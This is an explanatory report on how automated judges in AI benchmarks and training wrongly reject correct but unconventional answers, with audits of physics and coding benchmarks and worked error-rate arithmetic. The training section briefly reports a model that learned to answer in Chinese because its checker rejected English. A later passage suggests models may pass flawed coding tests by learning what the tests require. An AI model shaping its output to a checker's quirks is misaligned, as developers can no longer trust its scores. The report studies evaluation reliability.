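# When automated judges mark correct but unconventional reasoning as wrong

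## What automated judges do and how their errors are counted

An automated judge is a program that decides whether an answer or a chain of reasoning is correct, or how good it is. Some judges only compare two strings of characters, while others are language models that read an essay or a mathematical proof and award points. Developers of AI systems depend on these programs because the systems produce far more answers than people could mark. Every kind of judge passes some wrong work and fails some correct work. Judges seem most likely to fail correct work when it differs from what their designers expected, such as by using odd notation or an unusual method of proof.

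### The main kinds of judge

The cheapest judge to run is a rule-based answer matcher. It extracts the final answer from a response, tidies it up (strips spaces, converts fractions) and compares it with a stored answer, ignoring the reasoning. Its accuracy depends heavily on the tidying. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 stored answers in ways that cannot change their mathematical meaning and ran the rewrites through four widely used matchers. The worst accepted 53.8% of them and the best 95.2%. Most failures had trivial causes. In the default setting of one popular library, spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of them, so an expression could pass while the same expression followed by a full stop failed.

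For computer code, the equivalent of a matcher is a set of tests that run the program and check what it does. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes one example, a set of 500 programming tasks called SWE-bench Verified. In each task, the model receives a description of a real fault in an open-source project and changes the code to fix it. It succeeds only if every hidden test passes. Those tests come from the change that originally fixed the fault.

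A language model can also compare the candidate's answer with the reference solution (the answer or worked solution that serves as the key). A typical prompt, printed in *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), instructs the model not to answer the question itself, only to return 1 if the two answers are equivalent and 0 if they are not. Model judges handle varied answers better than rule-based matchers do. *General-Reasoner* (2025) sampled 50,000 answers that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct; a rule-based matcher accepted 22.2% of them and a trained model judge accepted 78.7%. Gemini's judgments can also be wrong, but its errors alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

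Often no reference exists, so the judge has only the question and the proposed solution. It usually reasons about the solution in writing before giving a verdict. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied this arrangement in *Variation in Verification* because it is the one people need in practice, when nobody has the answer yet. In a halfway version, the judge writes its own reference first, so the reference is only as good as the judge. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) compared this version with the others in *No Free Labels*.

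Tasks without a single right answer call for a rubric, a written list of criteria the judge uses to award marks. A person or a model may write it. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which one component proposes criteria for the task and another checks the response against them. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, the judge divides 100 points among several headings, with at most 20 for the right result, and is told to give comparable credit to defensible alternative solutions. However, *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports substantial noise even among frontier models when they check detailed criteria for research and coding tasks.

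Finally, a step scorer, or process reward model, is a model trained to score each step of a chain of reasoning, not only the conclusion. It can locate the step where an argument goes wrong, but it can also reject a valid argument at the first unfamiliar step.

### Where the verdicts go

The most visible use of automated judges is scoring benchmarks, where a false verdict makes a model look better or worse than it is. Judges are also used to choose among candidate answers. Zhou and colleagues, for instance, drew 64 responses to each problem and kept the ones the judge marked correct. A wrongful rejection there throws away a good answer, perhaps the only one.

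The third use is training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a question several times, the judge gives each attempt a 1 or a 0, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of judge errors in this setting. The usual algorithm compares each attempt with the others on the same question, so the model learns nothing from a question if the judge fails every attempt. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that early in training, a rule-based checker marked every attempt wrong on about 50% of questions. When language models re-marked the same attempts, the figure was 35%. Models also adapt to the judge's quirks. In one experiment described in *Checking the Checkers*, the checker rejected answers in English, and the model learned to answer in Chinese.

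### Two errors with too many names

An automated judge makes a false rejection when it marks correct reasoning as wrong, and a false acceptance when it marks wrong reasoning as correct. The false-rejection rate is the share of correct reasoning that the judge rejects. Many papers instead report the true positive rate, the share of correct reasoning that the judge accepts, which equals one minus the false-rejection rate.

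The terms "false positive" and "false negative" are best avoided, because researchers use them in opposite ways. Gupta and Joshi use "false positive" for rewarding a wrong answer. *LSR-Ben* (2026), a benchmark for step scorers, uses it when the model flags an error before the first real one, and so marks a valid step as wrong. Nusrat (2026), in *MedPhysBench*, a benchmark of medical physics calculations, uses a clearer term, "false alarm", for a correct calculation that a model judges incorrect.

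*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) adds a third sense, a right final answer reached by flawed reasoning. An answer matcher passes such a solution, which is a false acceptance only if the judge was supposed to check the argument. But an error in the reasoning doesn't always invalidate the argument. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 24 chains of reasoning that contained an error and still reached the correct answer. The argument for the answer failed in only two. The rest had slips that the model repaired or left in an abandoned attempt, mistakes in side remarks, or numerical errors too small to matter. By most examiners' standards, a judge that failed all 24 would be wrong about many of them.

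The denominators of error rates cause as much confusion as their names. Xu and colleagues collected about 226,000 responses that a rule-based checker had rejected and found that 38.5% of them were correct. Their abstract describes this as over 38% of model-generated responses, which sounds like a false-rejection rate. But the figure is the share of rejections that were mistaken, and the false-rejection rate could be far lower.

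Which error is more common also varies from judge to judge. On MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems, one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey measured 10.4% false rejections and no false acceptances for a rule-based checker, compared with 16.2% false rejections and 33.6% false acceptances for a language model judge. Rule-based checkers generally reject too much and model judges accept too much, but there are exceptions. Gupta and Joshi also cite a reward model that wrongly rejected 39.2% of correct responses and wrongly accepted only 2.0% of incorrect ones.

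### Three ways to be unconventional

Reasoning is unconventional when it is valid but differs in form, method or conclusion from the reference solution or from what the judge would have produced.

The most superficial case is a correct answer in an unexpected form, such as 0.5 where the key has 1/2, or an inequality where the key has an interval. Xu and colleagues sorted the correct answers in their data that had been marked wrong, and found that the most common cause was natural language in the answer, followed by formatting and then notation. Better rules can fix many of these errors.

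An unusual route is harder to judge, since the judge has to follow an argument it may not have seen before. OpenAI gives an example from SWE-bench Verified. The developers who fixed a fault in pylint, a tool that checks Python code, wrote a new function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name. The task description never mentions the name, so a model that repairs the fault but calls its function something else fails. *Benchmark Factory* (2026) points to the same cause in a different grading system. Engineers reviewed 58 of that system's verdicts and rated five wrong. All five were rejections, on tasks whose description left out details that the developers' patch contained.

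Designers of proof graders know about the problem. One grading prompt reproduced in *QED-Nano* (2026) includes an instruction to treat the reference solution as "an anchor for sufficiency, not exclusivity". For *RefGrader* (2025), Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues gathered many human solutions to each olympiad problem. Their grader sorts these into groups, finds the group closest to the submitted proof and builds the marking scheme from it. This helps only if someone has already solved the problem in a similar way. The grader also treats a contradiction with the chosen reference as proof of an error.

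An unexpected conclusion is the worst case, because the judge's own instructions count against it. *QEDBENCH* (2026) gives an example in which the solver had to prove that a property of networks is equivalent to two conditions together. The claim was false, and the solver gave a valid counterexample to one of the conditions. The judge acknowledged that the counterexample was mathematically accurate but marked the solution down for refuting the statement instead of proving it.

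### Ground truth, thick and thin

Calling a rejection false requires ground truth, which is knowledge of the right verdict that does not depend on the judge under test. A reference solution is meant to provide it but can be wrong. Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 mathematics and reasoning questions of MT-Bench, a popular test of chat models, and found that 15 of the model-written references were wrong or inconsistent. One gave the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3) as zero. The area is 3, so a judge that trusted the reference would have rejected every correct answer.

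Anyone can check a claim about a triangle, but ground truth is scarce where the right verdict is unknown, disputed, held by very few experts or known only years later. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) draw a related distinction between crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on the answer, and fuzzy ones, where reasonable experts may differ. They argue that human judgement is systematically flawed on some fuzzy tasks, so even expert agreement is weak evidence that an answer is right. Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, the supposed medium for light, which nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted until the experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 dislodged it. A judge calibrated on expert opinion in 1880 would presumably have marked a student wrong for denying that the aether existed.

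A more ordinary problem is that experts are scarce. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics and doubt that any single physicist could attempt more than a fraction of them. They asked for numerical answers to avoid using a language model as judge, which they regarded as an extra source of error. When a question has no numerical answer, researchers use other ways to check responses. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) uses expert ratings of 951 critiques on topics such as ethics and decision theory. *ForeSci* (2026) has models make research judgements as of a past date and checks them against evidence published afterwards.

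### What happens when most solutions are correct

If a judge rejects 5% of correct solutions and 90% of wrong ones, then out of 1,000 solutions, 900 of them correct, it rejects 45 correct ones and 90 wrong ones, so a third of its 135 rejections are mistakes. If the solver improves to 980 correct solutions and the judge's error rates stay the same, the judge rejects 49 correct solutions and 18 wrong ones, so 73% of its 67 rejections are mistakes.

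| Correct solutions out of 1,000 | Correct solutions rejected | Wrong solutions rejected | Share of rejections that are mistakes | Score the judge reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 25 | 450 | 5% | 52.5% |
| 900 | 45 | 90 | 33% | 86.5% |
| 980 | 49 | 18 | 73% | 93.3% |

In general, if $p$ is the share of correct solutions, $a$ the false-rejection rate and $b$ the share of wrong solutions that the judge rejects, the mistaken share of rejections is

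$$\frac{ap}{ap + b(1-p)}$$

With these rates, it passes one half when the solver's accuracy reaches about 94.7%. The last column of the table shows that the same judge slightly raises a weak solver's score and lowers a strong one's by nearly five points. A formula can correct the scores if both error rates are known.

In practice, a judge's rates vary with the strength of the solver, and this may well raise the mistaken share further. Zhou and colleagues found that judges find stronger solvers' errors much harder to detect but get only slightly better at recognising their correct answers, so $b$ falls a lot and $a$ only a little.

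The bottom row of the table also has real examples. The best system that Chandra and colleagues tested scored 98%. The four best models in Nusrat's study scored between 99.3% and 100% on calculation and had nine answers marked wrong in total. Five of the nine contained real errors. The other four followed the official report on radiation shielding on points that the benchmark's items had misstated or left open.

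In programming, too, many of the problems that models fail to solve are themselves faulty, and the evidence is on a larger scale. OpenAI had experienced engineers audit 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and 59.4% had material flaws in the tests or the description. That figure applies only to the audited problems, not to the whole benchmark. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) reports on tasks that a model had never solved and then attempted 16 more times with a larger budget. Of those that stayed unsolved, 79.2% had tests flagged for rejecting correct fixes, against 34.4% of those that the model solved at least once. The flags came from an automated audit, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of the tasks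 in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor, are broken, some because the tests are too strict and some because they accept incomplete work.

The same arithmetic applies to a model that checks people's work. Nusrat showed twelve models a colleague's calculation, which was correct half the time, and asked whether it was right. Errors would be much rarer in a clinic. Nusrat estimates that if only 1% of calculations were wrong and the models saw only the colleague's result, at most 9% of the alarms from four of the twelve models would point to a real error.

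### What an average hides

A judge can have a low false-rejection rate overall and still reject a large share of correct but unconventional work. Suppose that 5% of correct solutions are unconventional, and the judge rejects 40% of those and 1% of the rest. Out of 1,000 correct solutions, it rejects 20 of the 50 unconventional ones and about 10 of the other 950. Its overall false-rejection rate is only about 3%, but about two thirds of the solutions it wrongly rejects are unconventional.

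These figures are invented, but real error rates can be similarly uneven. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a judge without a reference rejected 49.0% of the correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest. Correct responses to hard problems are not necessarily unconventional, though, and hardly anyone reports rates for unconventional solutions separately. Random spot checks would need a large sample to measure those rates. In the invented case, an auditor who re-marked 100 correct solutions would expect to find five unconventional ones, two of them rejected, which is too few to distinguish a pattern from chance.

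## Physics benchmarks: experts re-mark answers that were graded wrong

Physics is a convenient field for finding false rejections because most benchmark questions ask for one number or formula, and a specialist who doubts the stored answer can derive it again. In September 2026, a team led from Yale University checked six benchmarks this way in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Their starting point was that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored only 47.3% on the physics questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a large benchmark of expert-written academic questions, even though physicists who used such models in their own work reported that they were very capable. Faculty members and graduate researchers reviewed the questions and attributed most of the lost marks to the benchmarks rather than the models.

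### Three labels for a lost mark

Three of the six benchmarks reuse existing exercises and examination questions. UGPhysics covers undergraduate courses, PHYBench goes up to Physics Olympiad level, and PRISM-Physics collects more advanced problems. Specialists wrote new questions for the other three. HLE-Physics is the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, CMT-Benchmark covers condensed matter theory, and CritPt contains research problems from across physics. The team marked only final answers, so a model could use any method.

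Auditors gave each case one label. A model error means the question and answer key are sound and the model's answer is wrong. A grader error means the question, key and answer are all sound, but the grader rejected the answer. A benchmark error means the key is wrong, or the question is ambiguous or lacks something a solver needs. This last label takes precedence, so auditors labeled a case with a defective question as a benchmark error whether or not the model's answer was good.

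On UGPhysics, PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and HLE-Physics, physics PhD students reviewed 250 questions on which the original grader had marked GPT-5.6-Sol's answers wrong. Two students reviewed each of 196 questions and agreed on the label for 140. A third review settled the other 56. On CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, specialists reviewed problems from their own fields, with one reviewer per problem. They were told to sketch an approach before reading any reference solution, and they repaired faulty questions where they could. CritPt's official answer keys are not public, so its reviewers worked out their own.

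Ansari and colleagues count 308 apparent errors in all, of which the models' physics accounts for 19.

| Benchmark | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors | Questions, before → after | GPT-5.6-Sol's score, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 | 100 → 87 | 26.5% → 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 | 100 → 74 | 13.0% → 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 | 100 → 82 | 83.0% → 92.1% |
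| HLE-Physics | 86 | 4 | 8 | 202 → 116 | 47.3% → 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 30 | unknown | 2 | 50 → 49 | 61.0% → 87.2% |
| CritPt | 21 | unknown | 5 | 70 → 54 | 32.3% → 87.5% |
| All six | 194 | 95 | 19 | | |

The scores are averages over four attempts, except the first CritPt figure, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis averaged over five.

### Right answers in the wrong form

The clearest grader error comes from a PHYBench problem. Three identical balls touch one another on a smooth table, tied together by a rope around their middles, and a fourth identical ball rests on top. Each ball weighs $P$, and the task is to find the tension $T$ in the rope.

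The four centres form a regular tetrahedron, so the line from the top ball to each lower one leans away from the vertical by an angle $\theta$ with $\sin\theta = 1/\sqrt{3}$ and $\cos\theta = \sqrt{2/3}$. Three contact forces $N$ hold up the top ball, so $3N\cos\theta = P$, which gives $N = P/\sqrt{6}$. Each contact force also pushes a lower ball outwards with strength $N\sin\theta = P/(3\sqrt{2})$. The rope leaves each lower ball in two directions 60° apart and pulls it inwards with $2T\cos 30^\circ = \sqrt{3}\,T$. Balancing the push and the pull gives

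$$T = \frac{P}{3\sqrt{6}} = \frac{\sqrt{6}}{18}P$$

GPT-5.6-Sol gave the first form, and the answer key has the second. The two are equal, since multiplying top and bottom by $\sqrt{6}$ turns one into the other. PHYBench's grader measures how far apart two expressions are and can award partial credit for a nearly correct answer, but it gave this one 0 out of 100.

In one PRISM-Physics case, the grader failed an answer that the reviewer described as identical to the key. The four-part problem was about a diver slowing down under water. The model wrote $m\,dV/dt = -bV^2$ where the key has $m\,d^2x/dt^2 = -b(dx/dt)^2$, which is the same equation because $V$ is $dx/dt$. The other differences were just as slight, such as an "approximately equal" sign in front of a rounded number.

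HLE-Physics uses a language model to compare answers, and one of its four grader errors is subtler. The question asks for the force between the ends of an isolated polymer chain when they are close together. In the answer key, the force is proportional to the separation. The grader rejected GPT-5.6-Sol's answer, a longer formula with an exponential factor, although the model had noted that it reduces to the key's simple law at very small separations. The formula also included a minus sign to show that the force pulls the ends together.

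Of the 95 grader errors, 88 come from PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, the two benchmarks with purely rule-based graders. PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics allow a rough estimate of the false-rejection rate, because the model had one attempt at each question in the audit. The PRISM-Physics grader accepted 26 answers and wrongly rejected 48. If all 26 accepted answers were right, the grader rejected 65% of the correct answers to sound questions. UGPhysics supplements its rules with a language model, and under the same assumption its grader rejected 3 of 81 correct answers, or about 4%. The true rates would be higher if some accepted answers were wrong.

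### Bad questions and wrong keys

CritPt's challenge 44 is to find the lowest energy of the Kitaev honeycomb model, which describes quantum spins on a honeycomb lattice, to three decimal places with all three coupling strengths set to 1. The question doesn't give the formula for the energy, which physicists commonly write with either Pauli matrices $\sigma$ or spin operators $S = \sigma/2$. Each term multiplies two of these together, so using $S$ gives a quarter of the energy that $\sigma$ gives, and a solver who reasons correctly can still miss the answer key by a factor of four. The auditor fixed the question by adding the formula with Pauli matrices. The audit could not establish whether GPT-5.6-Sol lost a mark this way, because CritPt's grading service releases only total scores.

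Other keys were wrong. An HLE-Physics question about the apparent angles between four stars asks for the ratio $(1-\cos\theta_{14})/(1-\cos\theta_{34})$. Its key was $-\sqrt{2}$, which is impossible because neither the numerator nor the denominator can be negative. The model's answer, $2-\sqrt{2}$, is correct. Whoever wrote the key got the algebra right but made an arithmetic error at the end.

The case closest to unconventional reasoning comes from UGPhysics. Physics courses teach that a critically damped oscillator settles fastest without overshooting. The question is whether, from certain starting conditions, a less heavily damped particle can return to its equilibrium position more quickly. The answer key was "no", in line with the standard teaching. GPT-5.6-Sol answered "yes", which was correct as the question was worded, because a lightly damped particle can return quickly to the equilibrium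 position and swing past it. The reviewer suspected that the question's author had meant to include "without overshoot" and forgotten. A judge that only compared "yes" with "no" could not detect this problem.

In a multiple-choice question from PRISM-Physics, the model had to select an electron's time of flight without being given a distance or a speed. It replied that the answer couldn't be determined from the information given, and was marked wrong.

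### Reading the new scores

Not all of the 308 cases are wrongly graded answers. On CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, the specialists examined every question they had selected, whatever the model had answered, so the 51 benchmark errors there are flaws in questions that may or may not have led to a correct answer being marked wrong. The figures are clearer for the 250 questions on the other four benchmarks where the model's answer was rejected: 143 benchmark errors, 95 grader errors and 12 model errors. If the auditors were right, all 95 grader errors, 38% of the 250, are false rejections. It is unclear how many of the 143 benchmark errors are also false rejections. Ansari and colleagues write that the model often gave a correct solution where the key was wrong, but an ambiguous question may have no single right answer to reject.

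These percentages are also shares of rejections, not false-rejection rates, because the students saw only questions on which the grader had rejected every attempt. The model had up to five attempts per question on PHYBench and HLE-Physics and one on the other two benchmarks. The students did not check the 252 questions on which the grader had accepted an answer, so a wrong answer that matched a wrong key stayed marked as correct. Re-marking could therefore raise the model's scores on these four benchmarks but not lower them.

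The headline result is that GPT-5.6-Sol's score on HLE-Physics rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the audit. The score rose because the audit removed 86 of the 202 questions. The model had answered about 96 of the original questions correctly, and about 91 of the 116 that remained. Removing the 86 is fair if they were all defective, but the result depends almost entirely on the auditors' opinion of the questions, and they sometimes differed. Two students reviewed 84 of the HLE-Physics questions and disagreed on 24. In 13 of those disagreements, one student blamed the question and the other blamed the model. If all 13 went back into the test as failures, the score would be about 71%, which is still far above 47.3%.

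Calculated the same way, the results on the rule-graded benchmarks look stronger. Better grading raises the number of correct answers from 13 to 70 on PRISM-Physics and from about 27 to 78 on PHYBench. On CMT-Benchmark, the team used the same grader before and after and dropped only one question, so nearly all of the rise must come from repairs to questions and answer keys.

Questions on the first four benchmarks were selected for review based on GPT-5.6-Sol's rejected answers, which could have favoured that model. Before the audit, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro led on PHYBench and UGPhysics. Afterwards, GPT-5.6-Sol led on every benchmark. But its rivals also gained a great deal. On PRISM-Physics, Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 11.3% to 87.8% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 from 7.5% to 84.8%, so favouritism can explain only a small part of the increase. The students also saw a preliminary AI review before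 choosing a label, which may have nudged two reviewers of the same question towards the same label.

The CritPt result is the hardest to interpret, because the Yale team had neither the official keys nor the official verdicts. Using their own keys, the reviewers found that GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% on the original wording of the 56 challenges they covered. Even if the model had failed all 14 remaining challenges, it would have scored 66% on the full set, about twice the 32.3% that Artificial Analysis reported. Some of the gap may come from the tools that the Yale team let the model use, but most of it probably comes from the official keys or grader. However, the reviewers could consult AI tools while deriving their keys, so they might have missed errors that those tools share with GPT-5.6-Sol. In a separate audit, Anthropic obtained expert corrections to 31 of CritPt's problem statements,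 and its Fable 5.1 model scored 88.4% on the corrected version. This gives some support to the Yale team's result, although Anthropic has an interest in a high score.

The auditors did find real mistakes. In a PHYBench question about light from a sodium lamp, all four of GPT-5.6-Sol's attempts used the wavelength that the question explicitly excluded.

### How often checkers miss an equivalent answer

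Studies of mathematics checkers have measured the kind of error in the rope-tension example on a larger scale. *From Accuracy to Robustness* tested three popular rule-based checkers on answers from a strong open model. The simplest one, which mostly compares strings of characters, rejected 14% of correct answers on average across four collections of mathematics problems. The two that can parse formulas rejected 7% to 8%. On a more varied collection that includes physics and finance, the three rejected between 42% and 65% of correct answers. In one published example, a checker failed an angle of 45° because the key had $\pi/4$. In another, the key was $C_n^4$, the number of ways to choose four things from $n$, and the checker failed the same quantity written as $n(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)/24$. The checkers also rejected a larger share of correct answers from stronger models, which solve harder problems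 with more complicated answers.

Such errors accumulate during training. In the runs that Xu and colleagues studied, about a fifth of all attempts were correct but marked wrong. By the end, this had happened at least once on roughly half of the training questions.

Both studies had language models decide whether each answer was correct by comparing it with the key, and people who checked samples of these decisions agreed with nearly all of them. But this method cannot detect errors in the key itself, the second kind of problem in the Yale audit. If the key is wrong, the method counts a correct answer as wrong and its rejection as proper, so the true number of false rejections is probably higher than either study reports.

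The most direct measurement in physics comes from *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026). Liu, Li and colleagues wrote 75 problems in quantum field theory, the mathematical framework of particle physics, each with a formula as its answer. A computer algebra program first tests whether the model's formula equals the answer key. If it can't establish that they are equal, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 compares the two. GPT-6.1-Sol scored 68% on the algebra test alone and 100% with the second check. Taken at face value, these scores mean the algebra program marked 24 of the 75 correct answers wrong.

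A lenient second judge could produce the same gap, so Liu and colleagues had three specialists mark 60 responses from 15 models. The specialists agreed with Opus 5 on 98% of them, so leniency can explain little of the gap. Scores on the algebra test depend so much on how models write formulas that the ranking can change. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 85.3% on that test, 17 points ahead of GPT-6.1-Sol, but finished just behind it once Opus 5 had marked the remaining answers.

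Opus 5's instructions required it to fail any response without a box around the final answer. In one case, Anthropic's Sonnet 5 solved the problem correctly but received no credit because it left out the box. Among the stronger half of the models, nearly a third of the recorded failures were responses that had no box, omitted a part, or gave a related quantity instead of the one requested. A user who needs answers in a fixed format may want such failures to count, but if the goal is to measure physics ability, failing Sonnet 5 for a missing box is a false rejection.

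### Turning formulas into numbers

Chandra and colleagues, who built TheoPhysEval in October 2026, tried to avoid the problem of equivalent formulas by asking only for numerical answers. They rejected the option of having a language model rewrite each formula in standard notation so that an algebra program could compare it with the answer key.

The organisers' published example concerns axions, hypothetical particles that may make up dark matter. The original question asks for the rate at which axions turn into photons by scattering off electrons in a solid. The answer is a formula, and different physicists would use different symbols for the same quantities. The organisers added a property of the solid and values for the remaining quantities, including the axion's speed and the strength of its coupling to light. They then asked for the rate at two axion masses, 25 and 15 electronvolts, so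 grading only required comparing two numbers. They also supplied values for quantities that do not affect the answer, presumably so that the inputs would not reveal the formula.

Some evidence supports their caution about language models. *From Accuracy to Robustness* reports that one small mathematical model, acting as judge, accepted meaningless answers such as a lone bracket 44% of the time. But a much larger general-purpose model did so less than 1% of the time, and the specialists' agreement with Opus 5 suggests that a current judge would have handled most of the formulas in TheoPhysEval well.

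Numerical answers settle disputes over notation but not over conventions. After the final runs, an automated analysis found two problems whose wording, like that of the Kitaev question, left a convention open. The organisers then accepted every convention the tested systems had used, but a future solver who used another reasonable convention could still fail. Such failures are also harder to diagnose from a number than from a formula, which at least shows where a factor of four came from.

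One problem could not be converted. It shows a curve and asks for a differential equation with at most five terms and round coefficients whose solution matches the curve. No system solved it, and Chandra and colleagues concede that their solution involves some play on the terms of the question. With web access, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra failed only this problem.

### When the key itself is wrong

At first Astra appeared to have failed several other problems. The organisers checked these with the physicists who had contributed them and found subtle errors in the physicists' own solutions. Once the physicists had corrected them, Astra's answer turned out to be right in every case. With only 50 problems in the set, each wrong answer key would have lowered Astra's score by two percentage points.

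Specialists wrote these keys for problems drawn from their own research, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation for the errors. The calculations are long, and hardly anyone else could check them. Experts rechecked the keys because a strong system's answers differed from them. This is an effective way to find errors, but it misses any mistake that the system and the key share. A physicist might also be inclined to "correct" a solution towards the system's answer, though this is hard to do when the calculation ends in a long decimal number.

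Answer keys contain more errors when nobody has time to check them. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI tools for searching the scientific literature, checked 321 chemistry and biology questions from Humanity's Last Exam with one of its search agents and a group of independent specialists. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% depended on interpretation. Scale AI, one of the organisations behind the exam, later ran its own check and estimated the error rate at 18%.

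Metacelsus, commenting online on *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*, pointed to a question about the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. The official answer is oganesson, which physicists have only ever made a few atoms at a time. A chemist who answered radon, the rarest noble gas found in nature, would be marked wrong.

Hasty review partly explains the errors in Humanity's Last Exam. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong or misleading*, the expert reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy in full. The way the organisers chose questions probably caused more errors, because they wanted questions that the leading models of the time got wrong, and a question with a wrong answer key easily meets that criterion.

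Suppose people submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong keys, and the models can solve 80% of the other 950. The filter removes the questions the models solve, which leaves 190 sound ones. It also keeps all 50 questions with wrong keys, unless a model happens to give the same wrong answer as the key. The share of questions with wrong keys rises from 5% of the submissions to 21% of the finished exam, and it would be higher still with better filtering models.

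The Yale figures for physics fit this account. The auditors found faults in 86 of the exam's 202 text-only physics questions, or 43%, although they checked only the questions where the grader had marked GPT-5.6-Sol's answer wrong. Their definition of a fault was broader than FutureHouse's "directly contradicted" because it included ambiguous wording, so the two percentages are not strictly comparable.

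Programming benchmarks use hidden tests instead of an answer key. OpenAI stopped using one of them, SWE-bench Verified, in February 2026, eighteen months after releasing it, partly because some tests rejected working code and partly because models had seen tasks or their solutions in training. These faults can compound each other when a hidden test requires a function name from the original fix, which a model can reproduce only if it has seen that fix. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, and the best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. If that holds for the public tasks, models must be passing at least a tenth of them despite a defect in the test or the description. Some of those tests are too lenient, and in other cases the models may have learned what the tests require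 from somewhere other than the task description.

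## Judging answers without an answer key

The physics graders made mistakes even though they had an answer key. A judge without one has even less information, but researchers can still measure its accuracy by withholding a key and comparing the judge's verdicts with it.

### Harder problems, more correct solutions rejected

Zhou and colleagues ran a large experiment of this kind with 4,444 questions from 12 public benchmarks. The set included 2,347 mathematics problems, from school exercises to olympiad questions; 1,196 multiple-choice questions on college subjects; and 901 questions that test reasoning in ordinary language. Fifteen language models each attempted every question 64 times, and the same models then acted as judges. For each question and solver, a judge marked eight of the 64 attempts, selected so that four were right and four wrong where possible. The judge wrote an explanation,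 then gave a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect".

The difficulty of a question $x$ is the average success rate of the solvers,

$$d(x) = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{g} p_g(x)$$

where $p_g(x)$ is the share of model $g$'s 64 attempts that reached the right answer. A low $d$ means a hard question. The team sorted the questions by $d$ into four groups of equal size.

Judges accepted a steadily larger share of the correct solutions from the hardest group to the easiest. This held in all three subject areas and across model families. The share of wrong solutions they rejected showed no clear trend. The team published these results as graphs. In the study that Gupta and Joshi cite, false rejections fell from about half in the hardest quarter to almost none in the easiest.

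Acceptance of correct solutions followed the same pattern when the team reworded the judge's instructions in two ways, when they used a much larger model with 235 billion parameters, and when they used two models that reason at length before answering. The two reasoning models also caught more wrong solutions on easier problems, so for them difficulty affected both kinds of error. Their results are probably more relevant now, because leading models usually reason at length.

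Most of the fifteen models date from 2024, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the newest are from Alibaba's Qwen3 family of 2025. Current models would easily solve many of the "hardest" problems, so the exact rates are out of date, but the reason for the rejections may still apply.

### A judge that marks against its own mistake

One published case is a probability problem that the fifteen models solved in only 7.5% of attempts. Alice and Bob each have a bag with five balls, colored blue, green, orange, red and violet. Alice moves a random ball from her bag to Bob's, and then Bob moves a random ball from his bag to hers. What is the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents?

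After Alice's move, Bob's bag holds six balls, two of which share a colour. The bags match again only if Bob picks one of those two, so the probability is 2/6, or 1/3. Qwen2.5-3B, a very small model, got this right.

GPT-4o, acting as judge, marked the solution's answer of 1/3 as incorrect. Its explanation matched the solution in counting six balls Bob could choose and two that would work, but then gave the correct probability as 1/5, on the grounds that Bob must return the specific ball Alice had moved. That reasoning is wrong, and it would give 1/6 rather than 1/5, since Bob is choosing from six balls.

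Judges tend to work out their own answer to compare with the solver's, and the harder the problem, the more likely the judge's answer is to be wrong. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this habit may be one reason for their main result.

A little algebra shows why this would hurt correct solutions in particular. Imagine a judge that always solves the problem itself and accepts only answers that match its own. Let $q$ be the probability that it solves the problem correctly, and $m$ the probability that its answer, when wrong, coincides with a solver's wrong answer. Then

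$$\text{false-rejection rate} = 1 - q, \qquad \text{false-acceptance rate} = (1-q)\,m$$

In mathematics there are many ways to be wrong, so $m$ is usually small. With $m = 0.1$, if $q$ drops from 0.95 on easy problems to 0.40 on hard ones, false rejections rise from 5% to 60% of correct solutions, while false acceptances rise only from 0.5% to 6% of wrong ones.

But when a question has few options, two wrong answers often match. With three options, $m$ is about one half. A judge that always picks a wrong option rejects every correct answer and accepts half of the wrong ones, so on an even mix it is right only 25% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip. Zhou's team used a similar argument to explain why judges fell below 50% on some hard logic questions.

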